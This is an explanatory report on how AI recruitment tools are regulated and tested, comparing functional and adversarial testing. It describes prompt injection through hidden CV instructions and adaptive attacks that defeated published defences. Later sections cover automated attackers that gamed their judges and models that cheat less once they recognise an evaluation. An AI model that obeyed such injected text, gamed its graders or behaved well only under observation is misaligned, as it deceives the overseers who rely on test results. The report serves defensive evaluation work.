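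The manufacturer first works out what users have to do and how each step could go wrong. It identifies the critical tasks, meaning those that could cause serious harm if a user did them wrongly or skipped them. It then recruits at least 15 people from each distinct group of users, such as nurses and patients, and watches them use the finished design in realistic conditions. Testers record mistakes and near misses, then ask participants what happened.

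The FDA sets no pass mark for these tests. One serious mistake may matter more than ten trivial ones, so the manufacturer has to find the cause of each mistake and consider whether a better design would prevent it. The guidance also treats inappropriate uses that the manufacturer could have anticipated as a source of hazards, so user error is a poor explanation for a bad result.

The FDA has no authority over recruitment software, but its method would suit the recruitment tool well. The company could train 15 recruiters and 15 store managers, wait a day, and then give each of them one afternoon to screen 2,000 applications. Opening the file before rejecting someone would be a critical task. The testers would count how many people skipped it and ask them why.

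A test with 15 participants is likely to reveal common problems but miss rare ones. If one user in ten makes a particular mistake, there is about a 79% chance that at least one participant will make it. If one in a hundred does, the chance is about 14%. People also tend to behave better when watched, so the recruitment company should treat a result that shows no problems with some suspicion.

Since 2023, US law has required manufacturers of medical devices that contain software and can connect to the internet to include cybersecurity information in their applications to the FDA. The agency's cybersecurity guidance recommends testing whether the security controls work and looking for vulnerabilities with malformed inputs and cases of abuse or misuse. It also recommends penetration testing, in which people try to break into the device as an attacker would. The FDA thus expects separate tests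 for mistakes by a tired nurse and attacks by a hacker, and a manufacturer can't use a good result in one to excuse a gap in the other.

### New York City's audit of hiring tools

Under New York City's Local Law 144 of 2021, which the city has enforced since July 2023, an employer may not use an automated employment decision tool unless an independent auditor has examined it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates in the city at least ten business days before using the tool.

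The audit compares outcomes by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. For a tool that gives scores, the auditor calculates the share of each group that scores above the whole sample's median, then divides it by the highest group's share. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply to the supermarket, and 550 of the men and 450 of the women score above the median. The women's ratio is 45% divided by 55%, or 0.82. Auditors often compare such ratios with 0.8, a rule of thumb from 1978 federal employment guidelines, but the city's law sets no minimum ratio. An employer can publish a very low ratio and still comply with the audit law, although it would risk a discrimination claim.

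Auditors normally use data from real hiring, but may use test data if there isn't enough. The law does not require anyone to misuse or attack the tool. The auditor would probably not notice a hidden instruction in a CV, because the auditor sees applicants' scores but not how they got them. The calculation divides applicants at the median score, so it would also miss some effects of rejecting people at a different cutoff. If the median is 45 and a recruiter rejects everyone below 60, the gap between men and women at 60 could be quite different from the gap at 45.

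Misuse may even determine whether the law applies. The city's rules cover a tool when an employer relies on its score alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. A recruiter who rejects people by score clearly meets that definition, but one who reads every file and uses the ranking only to decide the order may not. The supermarket could therefore need an audit because its staff ignored the instructions, but that audit might not examine what they did.

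### Colorado, South Korea and the NIST guidance

Colorado had planned an approach closer to Europe's. Its 2024 act on high-risk AI required developers to describe reasonably foreseeable uses and known harmful ones, and deployers to carry out impact assessments. It also offered a defence to companies that found violations through adversarial testing and cured them, if they followed a recognised risk management framework.

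That act never took effect. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026), the governor signed its replacement on 14 May 2026. The new law applies from 1 January 2027 unless a legal challenge by the AI company xAI delays it. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) explains that the new law drops the requirement for impact assessments.

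The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* covers tools that rank job applicants if the ranking materially influences the decision, but it does not require anyone to test them. A developer must give deployers a general statement of the tool's intended uses and its "known harmful or inappropriate uses", along with its known limitations and instructions for human review. Limiting disclosure to known uses gives developers a poor incentive, because a company that never looks for misuse will have less to disclose.

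The law also limits the developer's liability in discrimination suits under state law. The developer is liable under the relevant section only if the deployer used the tool in a way the developer intended, documented, marketed or otherwise provided for. If the recruitment tool's instructions and advertising consistently rule out rejecting applicants by score, responsibility for that use shifts largely to the supermarket. In the EU, the provider would still have to consider that misuse because it is foreseeable.

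Colorado deals with the hurried recruiter mainly after an applicant has been rejected. The applicant can ask for a human review, as far as this is commercially reasonable, by someone who considers the primary evidence and "does not default to the system output". Only the attorney general can enforce the duties to disclose and to offer a review. Developers do not have to file test results with the state.

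South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026, and the government has promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. The act treats AI used in hiring decisions as "high-impact". Companies that provide such AI must have a risk management plan, protect users, arrange human oversight and keep records of what they did. They must also make an effort to assess the effects on people's fundamental rights beforehand. The act doesn't set out a test for misuse or a pass mark, though a sensible company might test for misuse as part of its risk management. For AI systems trained with exceptionally large amounts of computing power, companies must assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life and report the results to the science ministry.

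In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes voluntary guidance. Its 2023 *AI Risk Management Framework* recommends testing systems in conditions similar to real use and involving assessors who did not develop them. A 2024 supplement on generative AI recommends red teaming, including tests of prompt injection. Organisations set their own thresholds and need not show anyone the results. Colorado's 2024 act would have given the framework some legal weight by making compliance with it part of a legal defence, but the law that replaced the act has no equivalent.

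### What a fixed pass mark can and cannot do

| Rule | Who tests | What the tests cover | Pass mark | Who sees the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Article 55 and Code | Model provider, usually with outside evaluators | Large-scale risks, including under attack | Provider sets it | AI Office |
| China, GB/T 45654-2025 | Service provider or outside agency | Refusals and harmful content | Fixed percentages | Authorities, through filing |
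| US medical devices | Manufacturer | Use errors and security | No general figure | FDA, before sale |
| New York City | Independent auditor | Outcomes by sex and race | None | Public, in summary |
| Colorado, from 2027 | No duty to test | Not applicable | None | Deployers receive documentation |
| South Korea, high-impact AI | No specific test | Provider's risk management plan | None | Ministry, if it investigates |
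| NIST guidance | Any organisation that chooses to | Real conditions of use and attacks | Organisation sets it | No required recipient |

Only the Chinese standard sets the same pass marks for everyone in advance. A company therefore knows what it has to achieve before it spends money on testing, and it can't lower the threshold after a bad result. An official who knows little about language models can check whether 285 refusals out of 300 meets the standard. Two companies' results also look comparable, but they may not be, because each company writes its own questions and easy questions produce good results.

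The figures are less precise than they appear. Suppose a model would refuse 94% of the questions it should refuse. On a random sample of 300 such questions, it would still reach the 95% mark a little over a quarter of the time. If its provider tried four fresh samples, the model would have about a 70% chance of passing at least once. A fixed pass mark therefore needs a limit on retries or a requirement to report every attempt.

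The Chinese standard suggests that companies use a bank of risky questions to improve a model and then test it again. This is a reasonable way to make a model safer, but if the same questions appear in the final assessment, a good score may show only that the model has learned those questions. The standard also recommends updating the banks monthly, which helps with this problem.

The larger drawback is that the measure may have little to do with how a particular product causes harm, because a regulator that wants one number for every service has to choose something every service can measure, such as refusals. A model could pass all three Chinese tests and still put a dishonest applicant at the top of the supermarket's list. The harm would come from an ordinary-looking score that contains nothing offensive and that the model had no reason to refuse to give.

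A pass mark written specially for recruitment tools would be more relevant but hard to set, because a tolerable success rate could become too high if more applicants tried the trick. Suppose the law allowed hidden instructions to succeed in 5% of attempts. If 40 of the 2,000 Christmas applicants tried it, about two would succeed. If a video explaining the trick became popular and half of the 2,000 tried it, about 50 would succeed, and they could fill every interview slot. The provider is better placed than the legislature to judge what rate is tolerable, but it has a financial interest in choosing a generous figure.

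A reasonable compromise is to fix the test procedure and let the provider choose the pass threshold. Article 9 already does part of this by requiring thresholds to be set before testing. The law or a standard could also require random samples, a minimum number of participants, a record of every attempt and, most importantly, paired measures. For the recruitment tool, the provider would have to report both how many hidden instructions its filter caught and how many honest CVs it wrongly flagged. Both figures are needed because a filter that flagged every CV would catch every hidden instruction but also flag every honest CV.

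## How functional testing works

To run a functional test, the tester makes a requirement measurable, chooses representative inputs, decides the correct result for each, runs the system, scores the outputs and compares the score with a threshold set beforehand. When a system ranks people, deciding the correct result is usually the hardest part.

### From a requirement to a score

According to its instructions, the recruitment tool ranks applications by how well they fit the advertised criteria. A tester can't check this claim because it doesn't specify how good the ranking has to be. Suppose the tool labels every application that scores 60 or more as shortlisted, so the recruiter knows to read it first. The company could then require the tool to shortlist at least 90% of applicants who meet the criteria. As with the Chinese refusal tests, this requirement needs a second limit, such as shortlisting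 no more than 20% of applicants who don't meet the criteria.

The test inputs should be representative, meaning that different kinds of application appear in about the same proportions as in use. The company might draw applications at random from those that its customers' large and small shops received over a year. If they all came from one city-centre shop in June, the sample would probably contain too many students and too few people returning to work after raising children. Even a good random sample includes few members of small groups, so the company may have to collect extra applications from, say, people with foreign qualifications and report the results for that group separately.

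The test applications must be ones the developers did not use to build the tool. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 2* (2025), an international specification, defines test data as separate from the data used to train a model or to choose between candidate models. For the recruitment tool, it would be sensible to exclude from the test any CVs the developers looked at while writing their instructions to the language model.

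Article 9 requires the company to set its threshold in advance, which stops it from lowering the threshold after a bad result. The company should also decide beforehand on the sample size, the number of attempts and the rules for excluding faulty files, since changing any of these later could turn a failure into a pass. The company could reasonably base the threshold on how many qualified applicants recruiters miss without the tool.

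### Deciding what the right answer is

A test oracle is whatever the tester uses to decide whether an output is correct. For payroll software, the oracle can be a second calculation, but no calculation can settle whether a 19-year-old with a year of babysitting experience fits a job advertisement for "a responsible team player".

The company could ask experienced recruiters, but they may well disagree with each other. *Scalable Conversational Assessment* (2026), a paper on exams run by language models, reviews the evidence on human examiners. In one study, 28 graders of computing work used the same marking scheme but showed almost no agreement, and they were inconsistent even when regrading their own work. In a British medical exam, the strictness of the examiner alone changed about one in 25 pass or fail results. Recruiters do a different job, but the company should measure how far they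 agree before it relies on them.

Two recruiters can judge each application independently, with a third settling any disagreement. Dropping the disputed applications would be cheaper, but it would probably remove the hard cases and make the tool look better than it is. Either way, the labels will still contain errors. If 5% of the applicants labelled as qualified are really unqualified, a tool that judged everyone perfectly would shortlist only 95% of that group. ISO/IEC calls such labels "ground truth" but notes that they do not always match reality.

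Past hiring decisions are a poor standard for judging a hiring tool's outputs, because the tool could score well by copying old prejudices. Later job performance seems better, but the employer only knows it for the people it hired.

The tool's written explanations are also difficult to test, because many different texts would be acceptable. A tester can check each explanation against a short list of conditions, for example that it mentions only facts in the CV and doesn't contradict the score. A second language model can do this quickly, but someone then has to check that model's judgments.

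Even simple questions need careful auditing. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) uses families of closely related questions to study how reliably language models answer questions that people find easy. After testing the questions on people, the researchers had 251 families left, but they discarded 115 of these because of ambiguous wording, wrong reference answers, variants that had changed the task, or similar faults. A language model graded the answers to the remaining questions, and an audit found that only about 3% of the answers it had marked wrong might have been right. Those questions had short, objective answers, so a company shouldn't expect such a low error rate when a model grades explanations of why someone would make a good cashier.

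### Whether 92% is enough

Suppose the company tests the tool on 2,000 qualified applicants and it shortlists 1,840 of them, or 92%. Another sample would have given a slightly different figure, so the company needs to know how far 92% might be from the true rate. It can calculate a 95% confidence interval, using a method that captures the true rate in about 95% of repeated samples. The usual approximation is

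0.92 ± 1.96 × √(0.92 × 0.08 / 2,000)

which gives a range from about 90.8% to 93.2%. The whole range is above 90%, so the tool passes.

Suppose 100 of these applicants have foreign qualifications, and the tool shortlists 92 of them. The rate is the same, but the interval runs from about 86.7% to 97.3%, so the result doesn't establish whether the tool meets the 90% threshold for the group. At a rate of 92%, the company would need about 700 applicants from the group before the bottom of the interval reached 90%.

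The company has to decide in advance whether the threshold applies to the measured rate or to the bottom of the interval. If it uses the measured rate, a tool whose true rate is exactly 90% will pass about half the time. The bottom of the interval is the safer choice for a high-risk system, but it makes small groups harder to test. A company that can't find 700 applicants should report the wide interval along with the 92%.

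The formula also assumes the results are independent, which may not be true. If the tool misreads an advertisement, it may misjudge everyone who applied for that vacancy. Kelly and colleagues faced a similar problem with related questions, so they treated each family of questions as a unit when calculating most of their intervals.

If the 2,000 applicants came from only 20 vacancies, with 100 from each, and results within a vacancy had a correlation of 0.05, the interval would be about 2.4 times as wide, from 89.1% to 94.9%, and the tool would no longer pass. With ten applicants from each of 200 vacancies and the same correlation, the interval would start at about 90.6%. Sampling many vacancies is therefore better than taking many applicants from a few.

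### Consistency and average accuracy

An average can hide how a system treats individual people. Suppose two tools each shortlist 92% of qualified applicants. The first always misses the same 8%. The second has an 8% chance of missing each one every time they apply, because a language model can give different outputs for the same input. A qualified person who applies for four identical jobs through the second tool has about a 72% chance of making all four shortlists. Through the first, they will make either all four or none, which is much worse for the people that tool misses.

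Kelly and colleagues measured this difference between average accuracy and consistency. They ran 18 models six times on each of 544 questions, which were grouped in families of four. They then estimated how often a model would answer all four questions in a family correctly four times each, for 16 correct answers in total. The best five models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try but averaged 86% on the stricter measure. That figure would be about 61% if every answer had an independent 97% chance of being right. It was higher because the errors were concentrated in certain questions. Across all the models, roughly half the shortfall came from questions a model got wrong every time, and half from questions it got right only some of the time.

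These figures probably exaggerate how often models fail in everyday use, because the researchers kept only questions that at least one model had failed. Also, 73% of the wrong answers were errors in reading images, which matter less to a tool that receives CVs as text. But the results show that single-try accuracy is a poor guide to consistency. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 percentage points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on single tries and 29.4 points behind on the stricter measure.

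Settings also made a large difference. On mathematical and symbolic tasks, Gemini 4 Carbon scored 97.5% on the stricter measure at high reasoning effort and 55.1% at low effort. A recruitment company that tests its tool at high effort but sells it set to low effort to save money can't rely on its test results.

The company could test consistency by running each application four times and then trying variants that shouldn't change the score, such as a new font, a different name, or education listed before work history. It would count how many applicants crossed the 60-point line. This test avoids much of the oracle problem, because the tester doesn't have to know the right score to know that a new font shouldn't change it. But a tool that gave everyone 50 would be perfectly consistent, so the company needs the accuracy test as well.

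### What ISO/IEC TS 42119-2 adds for AI

ISO/IEC TS 42119-2 explains how to apply the ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119 series of software testing standards to AI. It is a useful guide to organising the testing, but it isn't a harmonised European standard, so following it gives no presumption of conformity with the AI Act.

Under the specification, testers start from the risks and choose tests to address them. Software testers commonly test small units of code first, then how the parts work together, then the whole system, and finally whether it is acceptable to its users. The specification adds two levels of testing for AI, normally after the unit tests. Data quality testing examines the data used to produce the model, and model testing checks whether the model performs acceptably in its intended context.

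For the recruitment tool, a unit test might check that the code reads dates correctly. A model test would give the language model complete, clean CVs and measure its scores. That test wouldn't reveal that the supermarket's personnel software cuts CVs off after two pages, because the fault appears only when the systems are connected. If the company tested only the finished product, it might see a bad ranking without knowing which part caused it. The company didn't train the language model and may know little about the training data, so it can do less data quality testing than the specification describes.

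According to the specification, it is essential to repeat the model tests periodically after release, to check that performance stays consistent. SGS's *Announcing the ISO/IEC 42119 Series* (2026) reports that in January 2026 a part of the same series on verification and validation was in draft, and parts on red teaming and on systems that generate text were under development.

*Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen et al., 2025) divides checks into controls, such as procedures and documentation, and tests, which measure how a system behaves. One of these tests, calibration, checks whether a system's stated confidence matches its actual performance. It would be worth running on the recruitment tool if recruiters take a score of 80 to mean an 80% chance that the applicant is suitable.

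All seven methods listed for human oversight are controls, such as confirming that a person can override the system. These seem insufficient for a tool used by hurried recruiters, because being able to override the system doesn't mean that anyone does.

### Testing in real-world conditions

Laboratory tests can't fully show what happens when real recruiters handle real applications. Article 60 of the AI Act, reproduced with the 2026 amendments in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), lets providers test high-risk systems in real-world conditions before putting them on the market. This option already existed for listed uses such as recruitment, and the Digital Omnibus extended it to many regulated products. The extension has applied since 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert.

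The provider must submit a plan for the test to the market surveillance authority. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 60*, the plan describes the objectives, methods and monitoring, as well as the places, people and period involved. If the authority does not reply within 30 days, the plan counts as approved, unless national law rules out approval by silence. The test can last up to six months, and the provider can extend it by another six by notifying the authority and explaining why. The provider must also register the test, and suitably qualified people must oversee it.

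Participants must give informed consent, and they can withdraw at any time without being disadvantaged. It must be possible to reverse or disregard the system's outputs. People who are vulnerable because of age or disability need appropriate protection, which matters for a tool that ranks applicants under 18.

The recruitment company could use such a test to find out whether recruiters read past the top of the list and whether the tool can handle the CVs that people actually send. If the recruiters decide without seeing the scores, the tool can't harm anyone's chances, but the company learns nothing about how scores influence recruiters. Showing them the scores makes the test more realistic, but the safeguards then have to protect candidates from harm.

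Consent can also distort the sample. Applicants who distrust AI, or who worry that it will misread an unusual CV, may refuse more often than others, and the tool would then be tested on an easier group than it will handle after launch. A six-month test that starts in March will also miss the Christmas rush. As in a usability test, recruiters may be more careful because someone is watching.

### When future inputs differ from test inputs

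Functional test results are a reliable guide to later performance only if future inputs resemble the test inputs. Inputs can change without any misuse, for example when schools introduce a new qualification. ISO/IEC uses the term "concept drift" for changes over time in the statistical properties of input data that make a model perform worse. Repeating the tests on recent applications can reveal such changes, especially if they are gradual.

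Misuse can break the assumption much faster, because people may choose their inputs in response to how the tool works. Suppose the tool shortlists 15% of unqualified applicants with ordinary CVs and 90% of those who hide an instruction in their CV. If 1% of the unqualified applicants in the test sample hid an instruction, the tool would shortlist 15.75% of them overall, which is below the company's limit of 20%. If 30% later did so, the rate would rise to 37.5%, even though the tool had not changed.

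A recruiter can also make a test result misleading without changing any inputs. If 1,000 qualified people apply and the recruiter rejects everyone who scores below 60 without reading their applications, the tool's 8% miss rate means that about 80 qualified people lose their chance of the job. The measured rate is still correct, but the company chose its 90% threshold assuming that someone would read those applications.

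A larger sample would not solve either problem. Using 20,000 of last year's applications instead of 2,000 would give the company a more precise estimate of how the tool handled last year's applicants. To learn how the tool responds to a trick that few people have tried yet, the company has to write the doctored CVs itself.

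## How adversarial testing works and how it differs

Adversarial testing starts with a person who wants something from the system that the provider does not want it to give. For the recruitment tool, this may be an applicant who wants an interview they don't deserve, or a recruiter who wants to finish work on time. The tester plays that person, looks for a way to succeed, and learns from each failed attempt. A functional tester must not work this way, because functional results are valid only if the tester chooses inputs without regard to how the system responds.

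Testers have no finished international standard to follow. ISO/IEC registered a project on red teaming, TS 42119-7, on 15 April 2025 and is still developing it. It is meant to give guidance for all types of AI on identifying risks and routes of attack, planning and running an exercise, reporting the findings, and fitting red teaming into a system's life cycle. A related project, TS 42119-8, covers systems that generate text. According to the ISO/IEC proposal, it will not prescribe figures such as a minimum number of prompts, so providers will still have to decide how much testing is enough.

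### From an imagined misuser to a confirmed failure

The tester first writes a threat model, a short description of what the misuser wants, knows, has access to and is willing to spend. The misuser's goal has to be specific enough to check, such as getting an applicant who fails the advertised criteria into the top 25 of 300, rather than just "manipulate the ranking".

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, distinguish three levels of access. An attacker with the most access can see the model's internal workings. One with less access sees the model's outputs and the numerical scores behind them, and one with the least sees only the outputs. Someone applying for a job at the supermarket sees even less, and may only receive a rejection email three weeks later.

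The tester should have more access than that, or the test would be too easy to pass. An applicant can practise at home on a similar language model, or learn the scores from a friend who works as a store manager. Nasr and colleagues follow a tradition in computer security by assuming that the attacker knows how the defence works and has plenty of computing power, so that the test measures the defence and not the attacker's ignorance. This assumption is harsh for a cashier's job, but thousands of people can copy a trick that one person finds, so the tester should be as capable as the most capable person whose method might spread.

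The tester searches in a loop, proposing some inputs, scoring the results and using the most promising to decide what to try next. A tester who learns only that an attempt failed has little to go on, but the recruitment tool gives scores out of 100. If one doctored CV scores 41 and a variant scores 48, the tester carries on from the variant. The tester may find in an afternoon what applicants would take months to discover from rejection emails.

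Next, the tester checks whether the failure is real. Suppose a CV with hidden text scores 71. The tester runs the same CV without the hidden text. If it scores 70, the hidden text had almost no effect. If it scores 35, the tester has probably found a weakness. The tester should run both versions several times, since scores may vary from run to run.

The tester then grades the failure by how much harm it could do, how reliably it works and how easily others could copy it. A line of text that raises unqualified applicants' scores by 35 points for most vacancies is much worse than one that adds four points and takes a week to prepare.

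Finally, the provider fixes the weakness and the tester attacks again, knowing what has changed. The tester tries new attacks as well as the old one, because blocking the old one may only mean that the provider has blocked one piece of text, and the next applicant may write a different one.

### Fixed sets, automated search and people

A company can attack its system with a fixed set of hostile inputs, with a program that searches for new ones, or with people. Fixed sets are cheap and repeatable, and they let the company compare versions of the system. But the ISO/IEC proposal describes red teaming as adversarial and dynamic, and contrasts it with benchmarking, which compares a system with a predetermined target. By that distinction, testing with a fixed set of hostile inputs is benchmarking rather than red teaming.

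Nasr and colleagues, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organisations, used all three methods to attack 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The developers of most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero. When the researchers adapted their attacks to each defence, they succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12 defences.

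Some of these tests used AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an AI agent does office tasks and encounters text that an outsider wrote to divert it. The fixed attack was a standard template. In the automated search, one language model proposed attacks and another graded them, with up to 800 queries per scenario. The table gives some of the results. The last column counts only the scenarios in which the search succeeded.

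| System attacked | Fixed attack succeeded | Search succeeded | Median queries to first success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5 Pro, no added defence | 30% | 100% | 13 |
| Gemini-2.5 Pro with the PIGuard filter | 0% | 71% | 46 |
| GPT-5 Mini, no added defence | 0% | 75% | 58 |
| GPT-5 Mini with the PIGuard filter | 0% | 49% | 82 |
| MetaSecAlign 70B, a model trained to resist injection | 5% | 96% | 37 |

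A company that used only the fixed attack would have found nothing wrong with GPT-5 Mini, with or without the filter. The comparison favours the search, which could try hundreds of times while the fixed attack never changed. But real attackers can also try again, so the search is a more realistic test.

To test human attackers, the researchers ran an online competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Participants and the search program attacked the same 29 scenarios. The program succeeded in 69% of them, while the participants collectively succeeded in all of them. Three people tried all 29; the best succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the program. Because the overall result compares a crowd with a single run of the program, it is weaker evidence for human superiority than it first appears. Nasr and colleagues think several independent runs would have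 helped the program considerably.

Defences can still help somewhat against attackers who adapt. In *IH-Challenge* (2026), 127 remote workers in the United States competed for a bounty by attacking three systems on the same kinds of task, refining their attacks as they went. They succeeded on 36.2% of tasks against GPT-5-Mini, 11.7% against a version given extra training on which instructions to prioritise, and 7.1% when a monitor also checked that version's outputs. The workers made more attempts per task against the two better-defended systems, so the lower success rates were not due to workers giving up early.

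The recruitment company would probably want all three methods. It could run a fixed set of tests every night and an automated search before each release, and use human testers for what the programs handle badly. A program can try thousands of doctored CVs, but it is unlikely to try opening and closing 200 files just to unlock the reject button. Human testers are expensive, however, and the quality of their work varies. Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari (2026), in *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security*, note that manual testing is slow and can overlook some routes of attack.

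### What 300 clean trials prove

Suppose the company has a large bank of hostile CVs, draws 300 at random, and finds that none of them fools the tool. If the tool failed on 1% of the bank, the chance of 300 clean results would be

0.99^300 ≈ 0.049

or just under 5%. The company can therefore say with 95% confidence, in the sense used for functional tests, that the failure rate is no more than about 1%. A handy shortcut is to divide 3 by the number of clean trials, which gives about 10% for 30 trials and 0.1% for 3,000.

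A rate of 1% sounds low, but a misuser can try more than once. The chance of at least one success in 100 independent tries at 1% each is

1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 0.634

or about 63%. Few applicants would apply 100 times, but 100 applicants who have watched the same video can apply once each. To keep their combined chance below 10%, the company would need a failure rate of about 0.1% per try, and it would take about 3,000 clean trials to show that.

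Both calculations assume that the failure rate stays the same and that the trials are independent. Neither is true of a tester who adapts.

The 1% limit applies only to the bank of CVs the company drew from, and an adaptive attacker will look outside it. Nasr and colleagues ran their attacks on 80 of AgentDojo's scenarios, and the fixed attack on GPT-5 Mini with no added defence failed in all of them. If those had been independent random trials, the attack's success rate would have been at most about 3.7%, with 95% confidence. But that limit would cover only the fixed attack, and the adaptive search succeeded in 75% of the scenarios.

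The 63% can be too high or too low. If the tool ignores a particular text every time, sending it 100 times achieves nothing. If the attacker learns something from each failure, the chance rises with every try, and 100 tries may make success almost certain. A similar calculation applies to the workers in *IH-Challenge*, where most combinations of task and system went to 17 people. If each person had an independent 7.1% chance against the best-defended system, at least one of the 17 would succeed about 71% of the time. The true figure is probably lower, because successes tend to cluster on the easier tasks, but it could still be far above 7.1%.

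Counting attempts doesn't produce a failure rate either. A tester who finds a working text on the 40th attempt has not measured a rate of 2.5%, since the same text may then work on nearly every CV. In the competition run by Nasr and colleagues, only 0.2% to 0.3% of submissions succeeded against GPT-5 Mini with one of the defences, yet the participants beat every challenge. Someone could report that result as an attack success rate below 1% or as a complete failure of the defence, depending on whether they counted submissions or challenges.

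The usual statistics work again once the tester stops adapting. The company can insert the text that worked, unchanged, into 300 randomly chosen CVs and count how many rise in the ranking. This gives a valid success rate for that attack, but no information about the next one.

### Reporting effort instead of a rate

Nasr and colleagues argue that tests can't prove that a defence is robust. The most that testers can do is try hard to break it and fail. Testers should therefore report how hard they tried.

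For the recruitment tool, the report might state that three testers who had broken similar products spent ten working days testing version 3.2, using 20,000 queries. They could see every score and a description of the filter, and none of them got an unqualified applicant into the top 25. The reader can then judge whether ten days is enough. It is far longer than an applicant would spend trying to get one interview for a cashier's job, but a business that sold doctored CVs to thousands of people might think the time worthwhile.

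The report should also state when the testers found their last new weakness. If they found it on the second day of a ten-day test, they may have been running out of ideas that worked, but if they found it on the ninth, finding nothing on the tenth is very little evidence that no weaknesses remain.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, has measured safeguards by how long its testers take to get around them. *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, a UK government announcement from December 2025, reports that testers once needed minutes to find a general way around a model's safety rules, but needed several hours for a later generation of models, a roughly 40-fold improvement. They still found a way around the safeguards of every system they tested. If passing had required that no attack succeed, both generations would have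 failed and the results would not have shown the improvement.

Effort is an imperfect measure too. Testers gain experience, so systems tested later face more skilled attackers, and an attack that takes a specialist a few hours may take anyone else a few weeks. Queries are easier to measure than skill. The PIGuard filter raised the median number of queries needed for a successful attack on Gemini-2.5 Pro from 13 to 46, but a program can send 46 queries in minutes.

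### The two kinds of test side by side

| | Functional testing | Adversarial testing |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Measure how well the system does its specified job | Find ways to make the system fail or cause harm |
| Choice of inputs | A representative sample, chosen before the test | Whatever seems likeliest to work, revised after each result |
| Stopping rule | The tester has run the planned sample | The tester has spent the agreed time, money or queries |
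| Meaning of a pass | The system probably meets its threshold on similar inputs | These testers, with this access and effort, found no serious failure |
| Meaning of a failure | Errors are more common than the provider allowed | At least one way to cause harm exists |

A single bad result therefore counts for much more in an adversarial test. The tool is doing extremely well if it misjudges one honest CV in 2,000, but when one doctored CV in 2,000 gets through, the company has to find out why, because other people may be able to use the same trick.

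The stopping rule also affects what the company can claim. Unlike a functional tester, an adversarial tester can stop early after finding a serious failure, since the failure is real however the tester found it. But the company can't then count the untested attack methods as passed.

The two kinds of test can use the same material. A hostile CV that a tester invented in March can go into a fixed test set in April, and from then on it works like a functional test of the filter. It is still useful, although it is no longer unexpected.

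### Teams that disagree and judges that are too lenient

The results of adversarial testing vary a great deal with the attacker. In *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026), several language models attacked the same target, GPT-4.1. On one set of harmful requests, success rates ranged from 11.6% to 90.0% among the methods with special training. One attacking model's success rate rose from 0% before training to 79.1% afterwards, so a company that had used the untrained model could truthfully have reported that no attack succeeded.

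Srivastava and colleagues warn that an attack success rate applies only to the session in which it was measured and may not be reproducible. They suggest repeating the runs to get a rough benchmark, and warn against comparing different applications by this rate alone, because it depends on whether the attacks suit the application.

Repeated runs, a clear statement of the attacker's skill and a control all make the results easier to interpret. *ACEA* (2026) describes an arena for testing attackers against defenders, including a defence that does almost nothing. If attacks succeed against that defence, finding no successful attacks against another is less likely to mean that the test missed them. The recruitment company could do something similar by giving its testers an old version with the filter switched off, without telling them which version it was. If they couldn't break that either,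 their failure to break the new version would be poor evidence that it was secure.

These measures help a company interpret its own results, but they don't make two companies' results comparable. A provider that wants a flattering report can still hire a weak team, and a regulator that sees only the success rate can't tell.

Critics also object that testers are too quick to count an attack as successful. *RedTWIZ* (2025) describes a tournament in which an automatic tool and human judges decided which attacks had worked. The tool accounted for most of the accepted attacks against all five defending models. Human judges accounted for a small fraction, and for one model they accepted none. The tool and the judges may have been looking for different faults, so the gap doesn't prove that the tool was wrong. But anyone who saw only the combined total would have learned very little about what the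 human judges thought.

Automated attackers can make this worse by learning to raise the judge's score without defeating the defence. Nasr and colleagues found that one of theirs had done this, and then checked all their successful attacks by hand. Their competition also used human judges when participants appealed against the automatic result.

Testers can partly avoid loose judging of a ranking tool by defining success in terms of the applicant's rank. For example, the company can decide beforehand that an attack succeeds if it moves an applicant who fails the criteria into the top 25. Nobody then has to judge whether the tool's explanation sounded suspicious. Someone still has to decide whether the applicant fails the criteria, so the testers should use clear cases, such as an applicant who lacks a licence the vacancy requires.

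### Models that notice the test

A model may behave differently if it recognises a test. Apollo Research (2026), which evaluates AI models, calls this evaluation awareness and warns that it could undermine the evidence. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) covers a pre-release test in which Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5.2 considered, in 96% of runs, whether it was being evaluated.

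A model may consider that it is being tested without acting on that possibility. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) examines the figures Anthropic published for the same model. Internal signs of test awareness were linked to a concrete choice in 43% of the audit transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic says little about how those choices changed, so readers can't tell whether the model behaved slightly better than usual or much better.

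A small experiment suggests that the effect can be large. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) placed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in a situation designed to tempt it to cheat. It cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when peralice added an opening line identifying the environment as part of a benchmark. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the rate fell only from 57% to 53%. The experiment took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative. It shouldn't be used to estimate how much other tests understate misbehaviour.

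Evaluation awareness is difficult to measure because, as *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) points out, asking a model whether something looks like a test is itself a sign that it is one. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

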